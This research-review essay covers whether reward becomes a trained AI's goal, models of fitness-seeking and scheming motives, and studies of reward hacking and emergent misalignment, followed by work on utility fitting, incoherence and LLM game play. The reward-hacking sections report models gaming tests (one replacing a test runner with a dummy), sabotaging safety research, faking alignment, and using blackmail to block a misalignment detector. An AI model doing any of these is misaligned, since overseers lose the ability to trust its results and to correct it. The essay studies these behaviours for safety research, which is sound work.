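In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward usually does not become a trained agent's goal. His example is an agent that earns reward for picking up litter. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those for recognising litter, approaching it and putting it away. Turner thinks it is usually wrong to read the reward as a statement of how good it is to have the litter put away, which the agent then comes to share. The agent may end up going after litter and be indifferent to the reward number, much as animals carry out old adaptations without pursuing fitness.

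Critics of the essay accepted the mechanism but doubted the conclusion. Suppose one policy tries to complete the task and another picks whatever action it expects to earn reward. They score equally well where reward tracks the task perfectly, but the second scores better where it doesn't. Working out what the grader will reward is also a computation, so reward can strengthen it like any other. If the system understands its situation well enough to do this, long training on imperfect rewards should favour the second policy. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the system tries reward-seeking at some point and that training continues long enough for the advantage to matter, both of which depend on the system's history.

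Another objection is that learning algorithms differ. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of them. KataGo, for instance, searches for moves that its network predicts will win, and its training rewards winning. Turner's argument applies better to a trained policy that acts without such a search.

Turner has since said that most reward hacking by language models is not evidence against his view. A model that copies expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which is different from trying to raise the reward for its own sake. He notes that Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function when Anthropic, its developer, tried to lead it step by step towards doing so. However, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an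 agent would acquire its goals before it knew what reward was, but a language model has read about reward before it is trained with rewards.

### Motives that training cannot tell apart

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* tries to combine both sides of this dispute. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern when the behaviour it produces earns reward. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the AI expects to bring about a particular outcome. As in other as-if models, the network doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a motive.

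The account centres on a causal graph. For a coding agent, arrows run from its actions to the number of tests passed and to the score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Both lead to reward, which leads to the pattern's influence on the deployed AI, and then to whatever the deployed AI brings about, such as long-term power. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, a modeller works out what an agent with that motive would do, then follows the arrows from those actions to influence on the deployed AI.

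An agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Whether training favours this motive depends on whether the agent can edit the file. Editing it earns no extra reward, because training uses the original rewards. An agent that can't edit the file does best by passing the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward.

Under this simple graph, three kinds of motive can earn the highest possible reward:

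| Kind | What the AI pursues | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Training selects for what it pursues | Continues to follow whatever is selected for locally |
| Schemer | A further goal that influence in deployment would serve | High reward lets it reach deployment | Tries to gain long-term power |
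| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together, the aims cover what the reward pays for | Varies with the aims, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

All three would hack the tests if that earned reward, so an optimiser model with reward as its objective predicts their training behaviour equally well. A credible offer of high reward for a harmful action could separate some of them. An agent that wants reward would accept, while one that wants lasting influence would refuse, because accepting would lead developers to remove the tendency before deployment. Both agents are fitness-seekers, so knowing that an AI is a fitness-seeker isn't enough to predict what it will do.

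On the post's account, a motive's chance of arising depends on the reward it earns and on an implicit prior, which covers everything else that affects that chance. Many current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have earned high reward, because they never tried them. Alchian made the same point about firms, where a practice spreads only if someone adopts it first. Scheming is somewhat more likely because many long-term goals would lead to it, but narrower aims have the advantage that an AI can act faster if it skips reasoning about deployment. Nobody has measured how much each of these considerations matters, so the account is more useful for listing the motives that fit a training process than for choosing among them.

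The account also omits two important influences on an AI's motives, as its author has conceded. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this could be the dominant influence. Motives may also change through culture during deployment, as AIs communicate with one another, keep memories and continue to learn. Much of what people want likewise comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors. If AI motives change in these ways, even a complete record of training would not be enough to predict them.

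### How a small initial lead grows

When two motives earn equal reward, the mixture present at the start can decide which one takes over. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* demonstrates this with a softmax policy. Let motives a and b both earn reward r, and let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that each one drives an attempt at the task. If training follows the slope of average reward, then

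rate of change of log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) × (r − average reward)

As long as some attempts still fail, r is above the average. If a starts out larger than b, the right side is positive and the gap keeps growing, because the more common motive is reinforced more often.

Suppose a wish to help the user initially drives 6 per cent of attempts and a wish to score well drives 4 per cent. Attempts driven by either wish always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other 90 per cent fail and earn nothing. By the time 99 per cent of attempts succeed, the wish to help drives about 92 per cent of the successes. If the starting figures are swapped, the wish to score well drives about 92 per cent of them. The success rate rises along the same curve in both runs, so an observer of training could not tell them apart, although the two models might behave very differently in other situations.

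If training penalised departures from the reference policy, the optimal policy would keep the two motives in their starting ratio, and the wish to help would produce 60 per cent of successes. The reward does not determine the mixture of motives in either case.

A model's starting point matters less when one strategy earns more reward than another. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and hacking succeeds on all of them. A model that rarely hacks at first can learn to work honestly, but it switches to hacking if training continues long enough. This is not path dependence, because the starting point only delays the hacking. With small batches of sampled attempts, luck also matters, and runs from the same starting point can learn different solutions in the time available. Geodesic presents these examples as illustrations and says they do not prove that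 language models learn the same way.

### A race between reward-seeking and ordinary skill

*Physics of RL* discusses when to expect explicit reasoning about reward to spread. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many training environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and then acts on that reasoning. Such reasoning has appeared in real training without anyone deliberately teaching it, but a model can also earn high reward without thinking about reward. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every situation.

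In the post's toy model, a fraction p of attempts involve reasoning about reward and earn s on average, while the rest earn l. The average reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and can change during training. If each follows the slope of R, their log-odds (for p, log(p / (1 − p))) rise at these rates:

log-odds of p: a × p(1 − p) × (s − l)

log-odds of s: b × p × s(1 − s)

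log-odds of l: c × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The constants a, b and c describe how easily each quantity changes. Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than ordinary skill does, and each kind of skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. A rare way of thinking can therefore start out better and still be overtaken by a common one, because the model gets nearly all its practice with the common one.

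When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can transfer to others. Suppose p = 0.01, s = 0.6, l = 0.4 and all three constants are 1. Suppose also that reward-seeking and the skill that goes with it transfer perfectly between environments, while ordinary skill does not transfer at all.

| Initial rate of increase in log-odds | 1 environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to seek reward, p | 0.002 | 0.20 |
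| Skill when seeking reward, s | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary skill, l | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With one training environment, ordinary skill catches up with reward-seeking after about 3.3 units of time, when the model still reasons about reward in only 1 per cent of attempts. That share then starts to fall. With 100 environments, reward-seeking keeps its advantage and accounts for half of all attempts after about five units. In general, the post finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when initial frequency and number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

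The prediction that varied training encourages reward-seeking depends heavily on assumptions about transfer. One reader of the post pointed out that ordinary skills such as arithmetic transfer well too. The model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that training uses all environments at once, and that improving at one kind of attempt does not help with the other. The post calls the last assumption probably unrealistic and proposes testing the whole model on language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities. The hypothesis has not yet been tested directly.

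### Training with and without permission to hack

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, some of which had exploitable tests. They first told the models about the hacks, either through hints in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents that described the hacks. Hacks could earn reward throughout, but Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover them without such help, according to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

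After learning to hack, the models also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to passing tests. They cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Preventing the hacks stopped the spread, and so did varied safety training. The most reliable remedy was telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Models trained this way still hacked, but the hacking did not lead to wider misbehaviour.

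Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this contrast with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, so a correct program could not pass. The model could pass by exiting early or by writing the expected outputs into its program. Afterwards they gave it other opportunities to misbehave. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AIs. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain a larger role at the firm by fabricating a human manager's rule violation. An automated auditor also probed it in conversation. The overall score averages ten measures, and higher is worse.

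| Training | Did the model learn to hack? | Misbehaviour on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests, no permission to hack | Yes, in nearly every attempt by the end | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Exploitable tests, with permission in the prompt | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to hack |
| Documents approving of hacking, then exploitable tests | Yes, in nearly every attempt by the end | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

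The tests gave the same reward for the same hacks with or without permission, so reward alone cannot explain the difference in later behaviour. The behavioural selection model suggests an explanation. If the prompt says that hacking is acceptable, a model can follow instructions and still earn full reward, so training should not weaken its motive to follow them. If the prompt forbids hacking, or the model already regards it as wrong, attempts earn high reward when some other motive prevails. An optimiser model could represent this by treating different motives as different objectives, but the modeller would have to know what the prompts said during training.

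The third row of the table shows that the timing of the permission matters too. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. Every run with the documents still ended up with more misbehaviour than any run that had hints but no permission, although the model's answers had suggested that the documents would work as well as the prompt. With five runs of one kind and four of the other, a complete separation in that direction would occur by chance once in 126 times if the documents made no difference.

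The documents could steer later learning when they taught the model a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote another set that linked hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that then learned to hack adopted those positions. They suggest that documents are less effective at overriding an association the model already has, such as that between hacking and bad character. This explanation fits both results. However, the documents also raised misbehaviour on the blackmail test before any training by reward, so they did more than add a harmless belief.

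### Where the wider misbehaviour fails to appear

Other replications have found much weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack in most runs, but usually behaved badly on only a few of the other tests. After training with hints, Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, framed a colleague in 18 per cent of tests and gave misaligned answers to broader questions about 2 to 3 per cent of the time. When it learned about the hacks from documents instead, it framed the colleague in 65 per cent of tests in one run and 39 per cent in another with a different random seed.

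Inoculation prompts, which give the model permission to hack, brought no clear benefit in this study. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different prompts, and the worst behaviour on two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because there was only one run per prompt and all six used a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which seemed to reduce misalignment in other runs. But it does count against assuming that inoculation works the same way in every model. Golechha and colleagues suggest that smaller open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, so permission would have less to correct.

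It is also unclear what inoculation does when it seems to work. A model might learn to misbehave only when the permissive prompt is present, and tests without the prompt would then miss the problem. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigated this by re-running seven set-ups from two earlier papers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If this happens, the prompt has changed the contexts in which the model misbehaves but may not have changed its motive.

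Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour beyond the reward hacking itself. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any hacks beforehand, and both learned to hack reliably. In one environment, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The same models can become broadly misaligned, as they do when researchers train them to imitate insecure code.

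Another experiment tried the opposite of inoculation, with a prompt that described hacking as unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models hacked less for a short time and then resumed, without mentioning the instruction. Misbehaviour did not appear elsewhere, as it should have if disobeying such an instruction always taught a model that it was a bad agent. How a model generalises from a hack seems to depend on what it already associates with hacking, and perhaps on how it learned about the hacks.

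### A drive for reward or a set of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them. The models hacked often on tasks similar to their training and much less on others, whereas a general drive for reward should have raised their scores fairly evenly wherever the reward could be exploited. In one maze task, a model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward. It usually didn't look for the file, but it succeeded on the few occasions when it did. In many other tasks, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped.

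This is reasonable evidence for habits, but a weak drive for reward would look similar, as would a strong drive in an agent that is bad at searching for exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that limited ability may partly explain the result, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more consistent reward-seeking. They also slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged exploration.

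Yudelson and Ivanov's result bears on the toy model's prediction about variety. Their tasks were more varied than those of Golechha and colleagues, who had expected more varied hacks to produce a more general tendency and more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov instead found less misalignment, and they suggest that varied hacks may teach a model separate strategies, while a few repeated hacks would teach it to see itself as a cheat. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish whether variety explains the difference. Almost all of the varied tasks also involved software, so they may still have been too similar to favour general reward-seeking.

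What a model writes while it works is only partial evidence of its motive. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before attempting a hack, whereas Kimi hacked without ever announcing it. A model may mention reward because it values reward, because reward serves another goal, or because it has read that AIs talk this way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face the month before seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored. That would fit an agent that pursues reward, but also one that has learned that studying the grader usually raises its score.

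### Predicting behaviour from training alone

If neither behaviour nor written reasoning identifies a system's motive, a modeller could try to infer it from how the system was trained. Brown and Young's maze experiments are an early test of a wider research proposal to do this for language models. Researchers would study many trained systems to learn how each kind of training changes a system's motives, then predict how a new system would behave in situations too dangerous to test.

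The proposal depends on four assumptions, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Behaviour outside the training situations has some structure.
2. A few interpretable quantities, such as how much an agent values each goal, capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict those quantities, without observing the trained system or examining its network.
4. The relationships learned from some systems also hold for similar systems with different training and in new situations.

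All four held fairly well in the mazes. The 24 kinds of object made 276 possible pairs, and 24 values were enough to summarise an agent's choices between the objects.

For language models, the evidence mainly concerns the first two assumptions. Their stated preferences are somewhat consistent, and this consistency tends to increase with scale, but their behaviour can also depend on incidental features of the situation. Nobody has directly demonstrated the third or fourth assumption, and the experiments on hacking suggest that the third will be difficult to establish. Jose and Stastny chose every document and reward themselves, yet a reasonable theory of how the documents would affect behaviour still got the direction of the effect wrong. The two Olmo runs that framed a colleague in 65 and 39 per cent of tests had the same documents, tasks and rewards, so a modeller who knew everything about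 their training except the random draws could at best have predicted a range.

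## Measuring whether language models choose consistently

Nobody can yet work out a language model's objective from its training, but a modeller might infer it from the model's choices. This works only if the choices are consistent enough for one objective to fit them. If a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no utility function can represent its preferences. If it answers the same question differently each time, one answer is little help in predicting the next. Researchers have tested language models for both problems, and the results at first seem to conflict.

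### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They prompted each model to pick the state of the world it would prefer and to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

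They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and that every variance is 0.5. The model should choose x over y 84 per cent of the time, y over z 84 per cent of the time, and x over z 98 per cent of the time. A modeller who fixed the variances could estimate the means from the comparisons of x with y and y with z, then check the prediction for x and z. Without this check the fit would mean little, since the modeller could find means to match any results from the first two comparisons.

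The fitted utilities predicted test comparisons more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, these appeared in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. A model that chose at random would produce them in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible results for three comparisons are circular.

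Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to such lotteries directly and found that these were closer to the expected utilities in larger models. They also tested 20 small scenarios in which one starting state was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting states as means to the outcomes, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

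These models may contain something like a utility, although the as-if assumption doesn't require it. A linear formula applied to a network's internal activity could estimate the fitted utilities, and in larger models its estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

### Order, wording and forced choice

Averaging over the two orders can hide how much the order matters. Suppose a model chooses x over y nine times in ten when x comes first and three times in ten when x comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so the fit shows a mild preference for x, although the model's answer depends more on position than on the options themselves. The average correctly ranks x above y but poorly predicts the answer to any particular prompt.

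Wording raises the same problem. In the web tasks that Mu and colleagues studied, reversing the order of the fields on a page changed the model's preferred action in about half of the situations. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison, so sensitivity to the prompt may be less of a problem for them.

Forced choice is harder to defend by averaging, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't express indifference or decline to rank the options. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues take the forced choices to reveal values that don't appear in the model's ordinary answers. But the model may have no settled ranking, and weak associations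 in its training text may determine its answer when it has to choose. Those associations could produce consistent answers without affecting how the model would, for example, allocate medical supplies as an assistant.

The useful test is therefore whether fitted utilities predict choices in another format. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answers with the utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive if there were many options, but an optimiser model using these utilities would have predicted up to 40 per cent of the answers wrongly. The answers were also only statements about imaginary situations.

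A utility function can also fit a model's choices well when the model doesn't give the same answer every time. In the example with x, y and z, the utility function fits perfectly, but two separate answers to the choice between x and y would disagree 27 per cent of the time. In the fit, this variation counts as noise around a stable preference. If the noise is large, a modeller can know a model's average preferences and still predict its individual choices badly.

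### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this variation. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model, then split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

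Suppose a question has options A, B and C, and A is right. We can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0). A model that always answers B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. All of this error is bias, so the model's incoherence is 0.

A model that picks evenly among the three options has an average answer of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its squared bias is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The model is right a third of the time, with an error of 0, and wrong two thirds of the time, with an error of 2. Its average error is therefore 4/3. The remaining 2/3 is variance, which is half of the average error, so the model's incoherence is 0.5.

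| Answers over many attempts | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B and C equally often, never A | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

A model that gives the correct answer, A, 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise has an incoherence of 0.80. If its mistakes instead fall randomly between B and C, its incoherence is 0.85. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes one recurring mistake from random ones when a model is usually right on a question. More generally, a model that answers B with probability p and A otherwise has an incoherence of 1 − p, so its incoherence rises as the mistake becomes rarer.

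For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version of the split based on log probabilities instead of squared errors. Hägele and colleagues report that the two versions gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have replaced. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. In all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

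Difficult questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. They found the same pattern when they split software repairs by number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The comparison does not rule this out, which weakens the inference that a model loses track of its goal as it works. Under either explanation, long attempts at similar questions are harder to predict.

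The effect of scale was mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings, but neither measured the mistakes of an ordinary language model. In one, people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, and in the other, small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure.

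In the imitation experiment, which does bear on the optimiser model, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to predict each step that a hand-written program took towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. A modeller who knew the objective could therefore have predicted roughly where a large network would finish, but not its exact path.

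Hägele and colleagues also reduced incoherence without retraining, by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. By the same rule, averaging 32 answers from the model that picks evenly among A, B and C would cut its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. The model's tendencies would be unchanged, so incoherence depends partly on how people use a model. Averaging is seldom possible for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that deletes files.

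### Whether incoherent errors rule out a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues infer that capable AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence differs from its ordinary meaning, and that the experiments do not support conclusions about future alignment problems. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the paper's findings but said they had revised the accompanying blog post.

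The objection about meaning matters for prediction. A model that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 and otherwise always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0.99, yet someone who predicts that it will answer correctly will be wrong only once in 100 times. The model that always answers B is as far as a model can be from optimising the designers' objective, and it is perfectly predictable. Incoherence describes only the errors that remain, so it can't show how well treating a model as an optimiser predicts its behaviour overall.

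The inference about wrong goals is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers measure bias against the designers' target and do not search for another objective that would fit the answers better. Suppose a model's goal is to seem less capable than it is, so it avoids the right answer but has no preference between the wrong ones. It would answer B and C equally often and have an incoherence of 0.25, even though every answer achieves its goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that errors with different causes and remedies all count towards the same total.

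In the comments, the researcher who defended the findings replied that a deceptive schemer would consistently achieve some outcome its designers did not want, and so would show up as bias. This is right if the test includes situations in which the schemer's goal and its designers' goal lead to different answers. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent kept running past it, so its errors would have been mostly bias. On its ordinary training levels, it made few errors of any kind, and the measure would have found nothing. Similarly, a model with an unusual long-term goal has little reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. The questions about accepting changes to its objective are more relevant, but they rely on what the model says about itself.

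Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into departures from the training objective and differences between that objective and what the designers intended. They think their tasks involved little of the second kind, but worry that it could come to cause most errors in very capable models where training rewards the wrong thing. Reward hacking is an obvious way this could happen. The results therefore give some reason to expect erratic failures on long tasks with well-chosen targets, but are much weaker evidence about models whose training rewarded something else.

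### Identical payoffs and different play

Games are another way to test consistency. If we treat language models as optimisers that maximise points, we should expect different models to play alike when they have the same payoffs, options and information, unless they hold different beliefs about their opponents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but in repeated play it may provoke retaliation.

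*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments between language models and simple programs. The models all received the same prompts, which gave the probability that the match would end after each round and told the model to maximise its total score. One of the programs, grim trigger, cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If the chance of ending after each round is p, a player who always cooperates with grim trigger expects 3/p points and one who always defects expects 5 + (1 − p)/p, so cooperation is better when p is below one half.

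| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating with grim trigger | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The points ignore a limit of 30 rounds, which makes little difference. The calculation covers only one opponent, but it shows why a score-maximiser should cooperate much less when matches are likely to end at once. Gemini did cooperate much less, but GPT-4o mini did not. The researchers ran each condition only once, and GPT-4o mini's figure rests on roughly 120 decisions because it dropped out of the 75 per cent tournament after two of its five phases. The difference is still far too large to be luck.

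GPT-4o mini dropped out because strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase and the others lost them. By the end, the 24 players were 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a program that opens by defecting. Someone who knew only the payoffs could have predicted that defectors would take over, much as Alchian's economist could predict the average firm, but the same reasoning would have been wrong about GPT-4o mini, which never adapted.

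These models were small, and some were already old at the time. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Many of the games had ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The models performed similarly to one another in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

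| Model | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 10 | Cooperated after the other player cooperated | Cooperated after the other player defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, defecting throughout earns 14 points and cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32, the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to playing this way. GPT-5 Nano makes the best choice in the last round but gives up most of the available points in the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 does well until the last round, when it often cooperates even though defecting would earn more.

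The overall cooperation rates aren't quite comparable, because the nine most capable models played only against fixed programs while the others also played one another. The two parts of the experiment should also have produced about 57,900 trials, but Affonso reports 51,906. Still, the models differ greatly in how they respond to the same move. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than nine times in ten and GPT-5 Nano about once in fifty, so differences in opponents can't explain most of the gap in overall rates.

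### Whether unlike utilities could explain it

An optimiser model can accommodate these results if the language models value something besides their own points, but the obvious candidate, concern for the other player, doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6's choices. Suppose a language model adds w times the other player's points to its own. In a last round against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above 1/4. A language model that cared enough to cooperate with cooperators would therefore cooperate with defectors too, which Claude Opus 4.6 rarely did.

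A preference for mutual cooperation fits better. Suppose the model values mutual cooperation at an extra 3 points, and expects the other player to cooperate with probability s. Cooperating is then worth 6s and defecting 5s + (1 − s), so the model cooperates if s is above one half. Such a model would cooperate in the last round with players who have cooperated so far, and retaliate against those who have not.

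A model with unusual beliefs could play the same way without any liking for cooperation. It might treat its own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose, especially if it believes the other player reasons as it does. If it expects the two choices to match with probability q, its expected points are 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. It should therefore cooperate if q is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent), even if it cares only about its own points.

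Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other player's choices were equally correlated with theirs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to signals that another player is similar to them. To separate beliefs from utilities, researchers could tell a model that the other player has already committed to cooperating. A model that values mutual cooperation should still cooperate, while one that relied on the correlation should defect.

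Neither explanation works as easily for GPT-4o mini, since its instructions stated the objective. It may have valued cooperation more than following its instructions, or it may have failed to work out what a 75 per cent chance of ending implied. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, OpenAI's model referred to the likely length of the match less often than Gemini did, and rarely changed its move when it did. That suggests a limit on its reasoning, which belongs in the feasible set. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that models can choose best responses to their own beliefs, but switch to simpler rules as games become more complex. These rules were stable and differed between models, so an observer could learn to predict each model's choices without assuming that it pursues an objective.

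Za and colleagues also found that some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. An agent that already maximised its points should not change its play. Opposite changes could still fit the optimiser model if one family had been cooperating too much and another too little, so that both moved towards the optimum. Otherwise, the families must have understood "rational" differently. One might take it to mean defecting, as in many textbooks, and another finding the outcome that is best for both players. The instruction and the payoffs were the same, so any such difference came from how developers had trained the models.

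Models can have different utilities in a game even though Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities of different models become more alike with scale. Agreement in one setting is weak evidence of agreement in the other, because two models can agree about most of the 500 outcomes in that study and still value mutual cooperation differently. The outcomes were also descriptions of the world, whereas a game requires a model to act on its values while predicting what another player will do.

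A modeller can allow for differences in models' utilities without studying training, by observing how each model plays and fitting a separate account of its behaviour. That account has to predict new games, because using it only to explain the games already observed would be circular. Za and colleagues tried this with 5 to 10 scenarios per model. On average, their method accounted for about half of the variation in the models' behaviour in other scenarios (an R² of 0.51), and at best for 70 per cent. A few observations of a model therefore helped considerably in predicting its behaviour, although much of it remained unexplained.

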